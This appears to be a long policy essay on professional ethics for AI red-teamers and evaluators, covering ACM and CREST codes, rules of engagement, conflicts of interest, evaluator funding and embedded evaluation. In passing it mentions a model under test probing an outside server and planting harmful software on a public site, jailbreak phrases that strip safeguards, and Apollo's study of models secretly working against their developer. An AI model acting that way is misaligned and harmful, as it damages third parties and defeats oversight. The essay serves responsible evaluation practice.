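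| Honesty | Disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties | Give objective opinions, state their limits, and do not withhold information about how a product performs unless confidentiality binds you |
| Scope | Access a system only with a reasonable belief that you have permission, or a compelling belief that access serves the public good | Do not exceed the scope in the contract |
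| Confidentiality | Keep secrets unless they are evidence of a breach of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the Code | Keep data and research from earlier assignments out of later ones |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion from ACM | Loss of a CREST qualification, or removal of the firm from membership |

The codes differ mainly in emphasis. CREST introduces its code by describing security testers as trusted advisers whose work should "benefit and protect Clients", whereas ACM puts the public first. ACM also requires its members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. Under the same rule, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its owners should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Most advanced AI models arguably meet that description. But testers rarely decide whether to release a model, and the executives who do may not belong to ACM.

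### Complaints and penalties

Under the version of its enforcement procedures archived in 2022, ACM considers complaints against its members, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of its ethics committee can recommend a penalty ranging from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, though an expelled member can still work in computing. If the member disputes the penalty, ACM's Council can hold a hearing, and three-quarters of all Council members must agree before a penalty takes effect. Members could once appeal to ACM's president, but appeals now go to an Appeals Committee.

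The 180-day time limit would be awkward for AI testing. Anthropic found the January intrusion after the limit had passed, so a complaint about anybody involved would have depended on the chair's discretion.

Victims may find it harder to complain to CREST. Under its *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025), only a client or potential client of a member firm, or CREST itself, can bring a complaint against a consultant. The owner of an unrelated website damaged by a test would have to persuade CREST to take up the case. Two CREST managers investigate, and CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. The consultant has to agree to the procedure beforehand and can appeal to CREST's International Council against the loss of a qualification.

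Many consultants may have no CREST qualification to lose, because the member firm decides who is fit for an assignment. In that case, the most serious penalty falls on the firm. This is sensible for freelance work because it gives the firm a reason to choose and supervise its subcontractors carefully.

### Rules of engagement

A general code cannot specify which computers a tester may attack at a given time. Security testers specify this in rules of engagement. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), who regard AI red-teaming as a branch of security testing, argue that AI red-teamers should do the same. Most of the group work at Carnegie Mellon University, some at its Software Engineering Institute.

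One review covered 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about red-teaming in cybersecurity. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the red team and the organisation under test agree on terms, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published research is a poor guide to private contracts, so AI red teams may agree on more than these papers suggest. Irregular's promise to start documenting each test's assumptions with its customers is better evidence of a gap in practice.

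Sinha and colleagues set out the duties that the host and the red team have to each other. A similar agreement could apply to an AI test.

The host decides what it wants to learn and which systems the red team may test, and the red team advises from experience. For an AI model, the agreement should name the model version, the safeguards that are switched off, the tools the model can use and the network addresses it may reach.

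The two sides agree on which attacker the red team will imitate, including the attacker's skills and resources, and the red team keeps to that. A state intelligence service would attack a model differently from a teenager using a chat window. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that many researchers who trick models into giving forbidden answers never consider whether an attacker could find the same information through a web search.

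Limits on methods, such as red lines and safeguards, prevent accidental losses. In an ordinary security test, the tester can read and obey them, but in an AI test the model may choose the next target, so the evaluator has to put the limits in the prompt and enforce them in the network.

The host specifies the reports and demonstrations it needs from the red team to fix the problems the team finds. In the cooking-assistant example, the dietitian's warning would have reached the developer if there had been a requirement to pass on written comments.

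The host promises reasonable legal protection to people who test in good faith, and those testers stay within the agreed bounds. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI companies often give no such protection to outside researchers.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before publishing. The agreement between a red team and its host should say which of them runs this process and how long the red team must wait before publishing. If the host runs it, the host keeps the red team informed.

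The last point matters most when several developers' models have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues give the example of researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed it. Google later released models with the same flaw. Better coordination might have prevented this. A waiting period is also harder to set for AI, because many known weaknesses in models have no complete fix. If the red team must stay silent until the developer fixes the problem, it may never be able to publish.

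Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs enough from other software to need separate disclosure centres and reward schemes, and that cybersecurity methods would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it. For most of the agreement, the dispute matters little in practice, since deciding in advance what a model may attack is useful on either view. It matters more for disclosure, where people in cybersecurity usually expect a reported flaw to be fixed.

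The table of responsibilities covers the host and the red team but not outsiders, such as someone whose website is outside the scope of the test. An agreement for AI testing should therefore also name a person who can stop the test at any hour and the firm that will notify outsiders if something goes wrong.

### One red-teamer and three developers

Suppose Ines, a freelance security tester, works for three rival developers. She belongs to the ACM but has no CREST qualification. She tests developer A's model through a CREST-accredited firm, under a contract that mentions CREST. Developers B and C hired her directly, without mentioning CREST. The ACM's code therefore covers all her work, and CREST's covers only her work for A.

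The codes are clear and consistent about what the contractor must do when a task is beyond her expertise. Suppose Developer B asks her whether its model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and she knows no biology. Under ACM's code she must tell B that she lacks the expertise, and B can then give her time to learn, hire someone else or drop the task. If Developer A had asked, CREST would have required her to consult a qualified colleague.

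During a test for A, the model finds an open connection and begins to probe a stranger's server. Ines has to stop it, because CREST forbids work outside the contract's scope and ACM does not treat public access to a system as permission to probe it. It is less clear how far she is responsible for what the model has already done. CREST makes consultants responsible for "individuals working under their supervision", which refers to people. ACM's rule fits better because it requires those responsible for an unintended harm to undo or reduce it.

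Now suppose the model has left harmful software on a public site, as Claude Mythos 5 did, and Ines could use a stolen password to log in and delete it. CREST's rule on scope forbids this. ACM's code permits unauthorised access to disrupt malicious systems in exceptional circumstances, if the person takes extraordinary precautions. In one of ACM's case studies, a security team writes a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy criminal services at a web host that has refused to remove them. ACM concludes that this can be consistent with its code. CREST's rule is the safer one here. Ines has just lost control of one intrusion, so she should call the site's owner before attempting another.

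Ines faces a harder problem if she discovers a phrase that makes A's model drop its safeguards and suspects that it would work on B's and C's models too. CREST lets consultants take their experience to a new employer but forbids them to use research from one assignment in another, and it does not explain whether a newly learned trick counts as experience or research. Under the ACM code, she should keep A's secrets unless they are evidence of a violation, and a weakness in a model is not in itself a violation. She should also report to the "appropriate parties" anything that might result in major risk, but the code does not define who they are. Neither code gives way to the other, because CREST does not allow another body's code to weaken its own and ACM treats the public good as paramount. Ines needs rules of engagement with A that specify who will warn other developers.

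Suppose a contractor does safety work for three AI developers, and each wants to know who else employs her. The ACM code requires her to be forthright about real or perceived conflicts of interest, and the same principle requires her to honour her commitments. If her NDA with one developer forbids her to name it, she cannot fully do both. The code gives her little guidance on resolving this conflict and doesn't explain when she should turn down a contract. Evaluators such as Apollo Research have written their own conflict policies.

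Finally, C decides to release its model although Ines has advised that she ran too few tests to support a claim of safety. If she were working for A, she would have to object in writing if overruling her would lead to danger or loss for the client, or if the request was illegal or unethical. She would not have to show that the client had broken the law, and A could not later claim that nobody had warned it. At C she has only ACM's code, under which it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders fail to act on a risk. She must first assess the situation carefully, because ill-founded reports can also do harm. ACM does not specify how serious the danger must be or whom she should tell.

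A single code might remove the contradictions between ACM and CREST. *Ethical Standards for Information Systems Professionals* (Ribeiro and Varajão, 2022) compared codes for people who run information systems with versions from three decades earlier and concluded that the field still needed a unified one. Meanwhile, new codes keep appearing, including one from ISC2, another association of security professionals, which Computer Weekly reported had launched a code of conduct to build on its existing code of ethics. But a unified code would not help Ines with the tension within ACM's own code between keeping a client's secrets and reporting a serious risk. ACM acknowledges this limitation, describing its code as a basis for decisions, "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". If so, the code is useful only to the extent that reading it improves people's decisions.

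### The 2018 experiment

CREST's *Code of Ethics* (2023) describes such a code as principles designed to influence individuals' judgement. The best-known test of that idea in software is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), a study of 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

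Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a control group, which learned only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on ACM's code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text in another tab. Everyone then worked through the same 11 dilemmas in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

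Seven of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students. The dilemmas covered topics including data collection, honesty towards customers and the responsibility to report a problem. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test.

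The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page that described the company. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. This result is especially relevant to evaluators, because their work depends on systems behaving the same way under test as in use.

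The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups of 49 and 56 professionals, a difference on a single dilemma had to be about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have a four in five chance of detecting it. The researchers also corrected for testing 11 dilemmas, which made detection harder. On the dilemma about reporting a problem, 71 per cent of professionals with the code chose the first action, against 59 per cent without it. This 12-point gap could easily be chance, or it could be a real difference that the study was unable to confirm.

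In McNamara and colleagues' study, the control group also heard an appeal to ethics, so the study compared ACM's code with a general reminder to behave well. A company that gives its testers no guidance might see a larger effect. The researchers also note that real decisions rarely offer just two options, and that participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work. The researchers had tried interviews first, but people could not recall their own ethical decisions or were uncomfortable discussing them face to face.

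Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. They also cite Harrington's 1996 research on computer misuse by employees, in which codes had little effect and a person's tendency to deny responsibility had more. That is worrying for work passed down a chain of subcontractors, where each worker can plausibly believe that someone else is responsible. The 2018 experiment did not involve AI evaluators, and no replication of it appears to have been published.

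In a more encouraging secondary result, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after finishing the questionnaire had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. This was not a randomised comparison, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Still, the finding suggests a cheap experiment. A testing firm could give half its new staff a code and the other half a detailed history of the Irregular case, then see which group checks the network more carefully in a practice test.

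### Training, shared expectations and discipline

Murphy-Hill told NC State News (2018) that it was admirable for ACM to keep a robust code up to date, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. Defenders of codes can argue that the experiment tested the wrong thing, because few people expect a document to change someone's character while they fill in a questionnaire. A code may work over years, as trainers teach it, colleagues come to expect each other to follow it and a professional body punishes those who break it.

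According to the literature that McNamara and colleagues review, a code helps to train employees, lets them think about a problem before it arises and gives them a reason to refuse. The last is probably the most valuable to a tester. One red-teamer in Ren and colleagues' study had a boss who wanted the defenders to win. Under CREST's code, that red-teamer could have pointed to a written duty to resist pressure to use inappropriate methods. The participants in McNamara and colleagues' own experiment had no boss to resist, so the experiment could not measure this benefit. It is plausible that codes help people who test AI to refuse, but evidence for this is still missing.

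There is a little more evidence about discipline. A 2023 article in Communications of the ACM reported that ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code of ethics, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM's committee on plagiarism and publishing ethics received about 100 complaints a year and could act on about 35. The low number of complaints under the code seems more likely to mean that members rarely think of using it than that few members break it.

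Plagiarism is far easier to prove than a failure to treat the public good as paramount, because anyone can compare two papers. Researchers also need ACM's journals enough to fear being banned from them. A code for AI evaluators would therefore be easier to enforce if it contained duties that leave a record, such as testing a network's isolation before each batch of runs and keeping the log. It would also help if the body enforcing the code controlled something evaluators need, such as access to unreleased models.

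ACM and CREST both keep most of what they learn in disciplinary investigations private, so other members seldom see how the rules apply to a real case. An ACM committee proposed in 2023 to disclose more about serious violations. ACM's lawyers warned of a significant risk of defamation claims, even if ACM left out the names, because people familiar with a case might recognise the accused. The committee had seen careers suffer merely because others suspected that someone was under investigation. Anonymity would be even harder to preserve in AI evaluation, because so few firms do the most sensitive work that a description of the test could identify the tester.

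## When does working for several developers become a conflict of interest?

ACM's code leaves Ines, the freelance tester, to decide for herself which contracts to refuse. Accountants have more detailed rules, because the largest accounting firms routinely audit competing companies. For them, having rival clients is not in itself a conflict. It can even protect their judgement, since a firm that doesn't depend on any one client is harder to pressure. A conflict arises when an evaluator stands to gain or lose from the result of a particular test.

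### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that accountancy bodies in many countries adopt or adapt. Its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) sorts the pressures on an accountant's judgement into five threats. These threats are circumstances, and an accountant can face one without being biased. The accountant has to decide whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, she must remove the cause, add a safeguard such as a review by an unconnected colleague, or turn down the work. Acowtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a study guide for accountancy students, defines the five threats, and its definitions need little adjustment for AI testing.

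Accountants say a self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest may influence their judgement. An evaluator faces the same threat when she reports on a developer's current model while hoping to test the next one, because she could lose the next contract if her report is harsh.

A self-review threat arises when someone has to rely on their own earlier work. Suppose a tester helped write the filter that stops a model from explaining how to grow a virus, and a year later the developer asks her whether it works. She may skip the attacks she believes she has already blocked. The definition also covers earlier work by a colleague at the same firm, so the firm can't solve the problem by assigning another employee.

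Advocacy becomes a threat when an accountant promotes a client's position so strongly that she is no longer objective. For example, the director of a testing firm might tell a parliamentary committee that a developer's models are safe. If her staff find a serious fault the following month, she will have to contradict herself in public.

Familiarity from a long or close relationship can make someone too sympathetic to a client or too ready to accept its work. A tester who has had lunch with a developer's safety team every day for a year may believe the team's explanation of an odd result without checking it, even though she would have checked the same explanation from a stranger.

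Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters someone from acting objectively. AI evaluators are especially exposed to it because they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. A developer can exert this pressure just by hinting that another firm might test its next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators. Pressure on a developer's own staff can affect evaluators too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, their former colleagues may now tell evaluators less.

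### The firm's conflicts and the individual's

When one tester has a conflict, her firm can usually give the work to someone else, but this does not help when the firm itself has the conflict, because her colleagues depend on the same income and owners. The table applies this distinction to five common situations. The remedies are suggestions for AI testing, though most have counterparts in accounting.

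| Situation | Who has the conflict | Main threat | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester owns shares in the developer under test | The tester, or the firm if it owns the shares | Self-interest | Sell the shares or keep the tester off the project |
| The developer offers the tester a job during the evaluation | The tester | Self-interest | Tell the firm at once, leave the project and have a colleague recheck the work |
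| The firm takes a second contract, with the developer's rival | The firm | Self-interest, if one contract is much more valuable | Disclose both contracts and limit dependence on either |
| The tester's partner helped to train the model | The tester | Familiarity | Assign another tester |
| The tester built one of the safeguards under test | The tester, and the firm if it sold the safeguard | Self-review | Assign another tester, or another firm if this one sold it |

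A second contract with a rival developer is the hardest of these cases to judge. If a firm earns about the same from developers A and B for the same kind of test, it has little reason to favour either. If A pays four times as much, the firm has a reason to judge A's models leniently, and B might reasonably question its comparison of their models. The contracts also create a risk that one developer's secrets will reach the other. Information barriers address that risk, but they don't remove the financial incentive to favour A.

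IESBA's rule on dependence on one client applies when an audit client of significant public interest, such as a listed company, provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years running. The firm must then decide whether a review by an outside accountant before it issues the second year's opinion would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. If so, it must arrange that review. After five such years, the firm must normally resign. An AI evaluator with four clients paying equal fees would exceed 15 per cent with each, and it would need at least seven clients to stay below that limit. There may not be seven developers of the most advanced models willing to pay for outside tests. A ban at 15 per cent would therefore exclude most specialists, but they could still publish the share of their income that comes from each developer.

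### Apollo Research's four rules

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published four rules on conflicts of interest in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The document describes them as some details of the policy, so the full policy may cover more.

Apollo does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome. This removes the most direct self-interest threat, a bonus for a clean result, but not the hope of repeat business. That hope can have the same effect as a bonus if both sides know that the developer will choose who tests its next model.

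Apollo also does not accept miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside the contracts for those evaluations. Without this rule, a developer could pay a modest fee for a test and then reward a friendly evaluator with a large research grant. If the rule covered only current evaluations, a developer could make the grant first and sign the contract later. The published wording does not mention money from a developer's investors or employees.

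Apollo recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating it. The rule is right for a tester who owns a large block of shares in the developer, but the published version leaves open who decides whether someone has a financial interest and how small an interest can be before it stops counting. The second question matters because millions of people own a little of Google's parent company through their pensions. The rule also covers only financial interests, so it offers no guidance for a tester whose brother runs the developer's safety team.

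Finally, Apollo turns down work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. This helps against advocacy and intimidation. For example, Apollo would have to refuse a job if it expected the developer to announce one favourable test and omit three unfavourable ones. Since developers often write their announcements after testing ends, the rule would work better with a contract that lets the evaluator correct a misleading account.

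None of the four rules prevents Apollo from testing rival developers' models at the same time. That is reasonable, because few evaluators could stay in business with only one client, and a firm that tests several models can notice when one of them behaves unusually. But the published rules do not cover what Apollo does when a tester is negotiating for a job with the developer whose model she is testing, or how soon she may test a model from her previous employer.

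### METR and the AEF-1 standard

METR avoids the self-interest threat of a fee by doing its risk assessments without compensation. It also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, which Apollo's published rules don't address. METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and to disclosing any remaining ones in its reports on companies.

METR uses its free model access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew it would take away some of METR's everyday tools along with the model being tested. METR could reduce this dependence by paying the public price for access for ordinary work. Like any evaluator, it would still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

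Evaluators have also begun to agree on common standards. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, a notice for the Forum's launch event, describes the Forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations and announces a new standard for their work. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to AEF-1.

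A standard of this kind is hard to check from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used public documents to examine twelve evaluation projects and had to judge their access and independence by visible signs, because the contract terms were secret. It also notes that AEF-1, designed for outside evaluations of developers' systems, fitted some projects imperfectly. An evaluator that claims to meet the standard could make the claim more useful by publishing its contract clauses on payment, termination and control of the results.

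### Fees or donations

Apollo and METR disagree about whether an evaluator should charge developers. Apollo generally asks for fair market value. It argues that, until the field develops better arrangements, AI evaluation should follow the example of larger, established industries, where assessors charge for their work. Fees let an evaluator plan ahead and hire without waiting for a donor. They also show the developer what a proper evaluation costs. Without them, the developer might treat outside testing as a favour from a charity.

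METR refuses payment so that it can remain independent and trustworthy. Its head, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to understand increasingly complex arguments about how developers train models and make them safe, so it must compete directly with those developers for staff. It advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies. Because METR refuses fees, donors have to cover its costs.

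Donors can have a stake in a developer's success. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. A donor whose wealth depends on one developer could still create a self-interest threat without working for that developer. This threat is weaker than that from a direct fee if METR has many donors and none can influence an individual report.

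Refusing fees better protects a single evaluation against an unhappy client, but it is less convincing as a rule for the whole field, because the number of evaluators would then depend on how much donors were willing to give. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An evaluator would then no longer depend on the developer it had criticised, but it might still depend on developers as a group, since the Forum is their industry association. Someone other than the Forum should therefore distribute the money. The arguments in this dispute are mostly based on reasoning about incentives, and the best experiments on auditors' pay come from other industries.

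### Recusal, cooling-off periods and a small field

Recusal has to begin early, because a tester with a conflict can influence the result by choosing which dangers to look for, deciding how to score a doubtful answer, or informally reassuring a colleague. Removing her name from the final report achieves little if she has already done these things. Her firm should record when she stepped aside and give a colleague the authority to redo any decision she made.

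A cooling-off period is a set time during which a person may not move between an evaluator and a developer it has assessed. American accounting law has a well-known version in Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. The section bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another specified senior officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began.

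The Act lets the auditor take the job, but the accounting firm then loses the right to do the audit for a time, so it has a reason to watch for employees who are about to join a client. Under the same rule for AI, if a METR researcher who had tested OpenAI's models became OpenAI's head of safety, METR would be unable to assess OpenAI for the rest of the year. The public might lose a capable evaluator as a result.

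Restricting individuals directly would do less damage, but this is hard in California, where several leading developers and evaluators are based, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. An evaluator could still ask new recruits to avoid their former employer's models for a year, since that rule governs what they do in their new job. It could also require staff to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and have a colleague recheck their recent work on that developer.

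People often move between developers and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started METR. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, the two dismissed OpenAI employees who linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators, were listed on a 2025 paper about monitoring models' reasoning, Balesni as a researcher at Apollo Research and Korbak as one at the UK's AISI. Such moves are often useful, because someone who used to work for a developer knows where the records are, and a former evaluator may argue for better tests from inside the company. But they also create familiarity threats, since a tester may have to assess the work of old friends.

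Strict conflict-of-interest rules can make work hard to staff in a field this small. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If an evaluation of a developer's biological safeguards needs six people and only eight know enough biology, three recusals would stop it. Grantmakers have faced a similar shortage. *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict policy for the Long Term Future Fund, explains that the fund expected to give much of its money to people its members already knew. The fund therefore decided that relatively few conflicts should block a grant or require a member to withdraw completely, and it compensated by disclosing more of them.

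This argument is weaker for evaluators than for the fund. A grantmaker who withdraws may take away the only detailed knowledge of an applicant, whereas an evaluator is valuable partly because people who cannot repeat the test trust them. Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were higher. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the volunteers did not discount it enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from a months-long evaluation, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict resolves it.

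A small evaluator can reserve its strictest measures for serious conflicts. Owning shares in the developer or negotiating a job there justifies recusal because the tester could gain personally from a particular result. A friendship, or a job that ended three years ago, may need only disclosure and a second reviewer. If the only available specialist has a serious conflict, she can explain the science to the team while others choose and score the tests. The report should disclose this arrangement.

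### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring such evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 29 September executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord commits its signatories to less than Amodei and Altman had pledged, because an external auditor need not be embedded.

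Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, including watching models during training and speaking directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The evaluators come from Accenture, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standard existed for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

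Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of this contract. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average less than a third of one per cent of that revenue. A nonprofit with a few dozen employees would depend far more on a fee of that size. Accenture's conflict comes from its other business. According to Tom's Guide, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a partnership announced in December 2025. If the evaluators found Claude unsafe for corporate customers, Accenture's consultants could lose sales.

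On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that its rewards should not depend on its findings. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, so it is hard to see how it meets the second condition. Anthropic could reply that embedded evaluation needs large organisations quickly and that most large technology consultancies have dealings with AI developers. Anthropic is also talking to METR about a role that METR would fund itself, which would avoid this problem.

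ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will work with other developers in similar capacities, and Anthropic with other evaluators. But an individual evaluator may not be allowed to work at two developers at once. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that talks had covered banning embedded evaluators from doing so, because the companies feared that trade secrets would leak. Such a ban would help with confidentiality, but an evaluator who spent all her time with one developer's staff could grow too close to them. To limit this, her firm could rotate her to other work after a fixed period. The talks also covered having the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they worked, which might make the staff they interviewed less candid.

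OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

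OpenAI presents this as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi accepts that this is plausible but argues that the evaluators' access is nothing like an employee's. They cannot read the company's Slack messages, can speak only to certain people, and have no project that checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. "Embedded" is a generous description of this arrangement, though the work could still uncover problems that ordinary testing before release would miss.

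The Goodfire agreement is closer to supplementation than to independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A bid like this resembles a job offer to a tester, because the firm's owners may want to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but a report on OpenAI's models should still mention the bid.

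Contracts can prevent some of these problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree beforehand on access, security, independence and legal protection, so that a developer cannot restrict access when a review finds something worrying. It also concedes that nobody can foresee every record an evaluator will need, and warns that too much control over the evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. The agreement should therefore include a quick way to ask for more access and a duty to record refusals, so that readers could distinguish a clean result from one the developer had made impossible to check.

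### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let qualified employees of aircraft makers carry out some of its checks. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt with it more directly. Since 2009, it has let Boeing select and manage these employees, known as authorised representatives. Boeing pays their salaries, but they represent the FAA's interests when they judge whether a design meets the agency's rules.

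In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives internally. In the survey, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (September 2020). Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people in total.

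The survey does not prove that pressure caused the crashes, because employees reported their own perceptions, and someone can feel pressure and still make the right decision. But the committee also found failures to pass on information. Boeing's records showed that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Authorised representatives knew this but did not tell the FAA.

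Congress changed the system in December 2020, but manufacturers still pay the engineers who fill this role. The FAA must now approve the engineers whom large manufacturers choose, and it assigns them advisers from its own staff. The law also protects the engineers' direct communication with the FAA and lets the agency fine supervisors who interfere with their work.

Embedded evaluators have one advantage over Boeing's representatives because an outside firm employs them. OpenAI cannot dismiss an Apollo researcher from Apollo, although it can decline to renew the agreement. But embedded evaluators have no regulator to support them. A Boeing representative who refused to approve a part could delay an aircraft, and since 2020 she has had a named adviser at the FAA to call. An Apollo researcher who finds a serious fault can report it under her contract, but OpenAI can still release the model.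 How evaluators are selected and whom they report to therefore need at least as much attention as who employs them. An evaluation firm could also copy Boeing's survey. If it asked its embedded staff about undue pressure twice a year, through someone outside the project, and published the percentages, others could see a problem before a disaster led a committee to investigate.

### Shares in a rival

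Suppose Leila works for an evaluator and still owns $200,000 of shares in developer A, where she used to be an engineer. Her firm asks her to test a model from developer B, A's main rival. She owns no shares in B.

Apollo's published rule would not clearly require Leila to recuse herself, because it covers a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. IESBA's ban on owning shares in an audit client would not apply either, since her shares are in A and the client is B. But under IESBA's general test, a reasonable outsider would probably object, because she would gain $10,000 if her report delayed B's launch and A's shares rose by 5 per cent as customers switched.

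She might also have a reason to go easy on B. If she found a weakness in B's models that A's models shared, investors could sell shares in both companies. Disclosing that she owns shares in A is therefore not enough, because readers still couldn't tell whether to expect a report that is too harsh or too kind.

The simplest solution would be for Leila to sell her shares, but if A is not yet listed on a stock exchange, she may have to wait until the company allows a sale. Until then, her firm should keep her out of the evaluations of both A and B, including the choice of tests and the scoring. Reassigning her to developer C would not help, because C also competes with A. She can still write tests that the firm will use on every developer's models, provided that a colleague without shares has the final say on them. Because shares in one leading developer give a tester a financial interest in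 how all its rivals perform, an evaluator should ask about shares before hiring someone and agree on a date for selling them.

A small holding through a broad pension fund should not disqualify anyone, because the amount at stake is tiny and a strict ban would exclude almost everyone with savings. Her firm should set the threshold in advance and apply it to her partner's investments too, since the household would benefit just as much from those.

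## What must evaluators keep confidential, and what must they disclose?

Selling her shares would end Leila's financial interest in developer A, but she would still know how A builds its models. An evaluator with several clients learns things that each client wants to keep from the others. The public, or a rival developer, has good reason to want some of this information. Lawyers tend to label all of it "confidential", although people have very different reasons for wanting parts of it kept quiet.

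### Four kinds of information

No rule in force sorts an evaluator's information in the following way, but the distinctions help to settle who should learn what.

| Information | Example | Who can fairly ask for secrecy | Who can fairly ask to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The design of an unreleased model | The developer | Normally nobody outside the evaluation, unless the secret hides a serious danger |
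| Dangerous technical findings | A phrase that makes a model drop its safeguards | Anyone whom misuse could harm | The developer, other developers with the same weakness, and government institutes |
| Test material | Questions that the evaluator will use again | The evaluator, and anyone who relies on its later results | Reviewers who check the test under controlled conditions |
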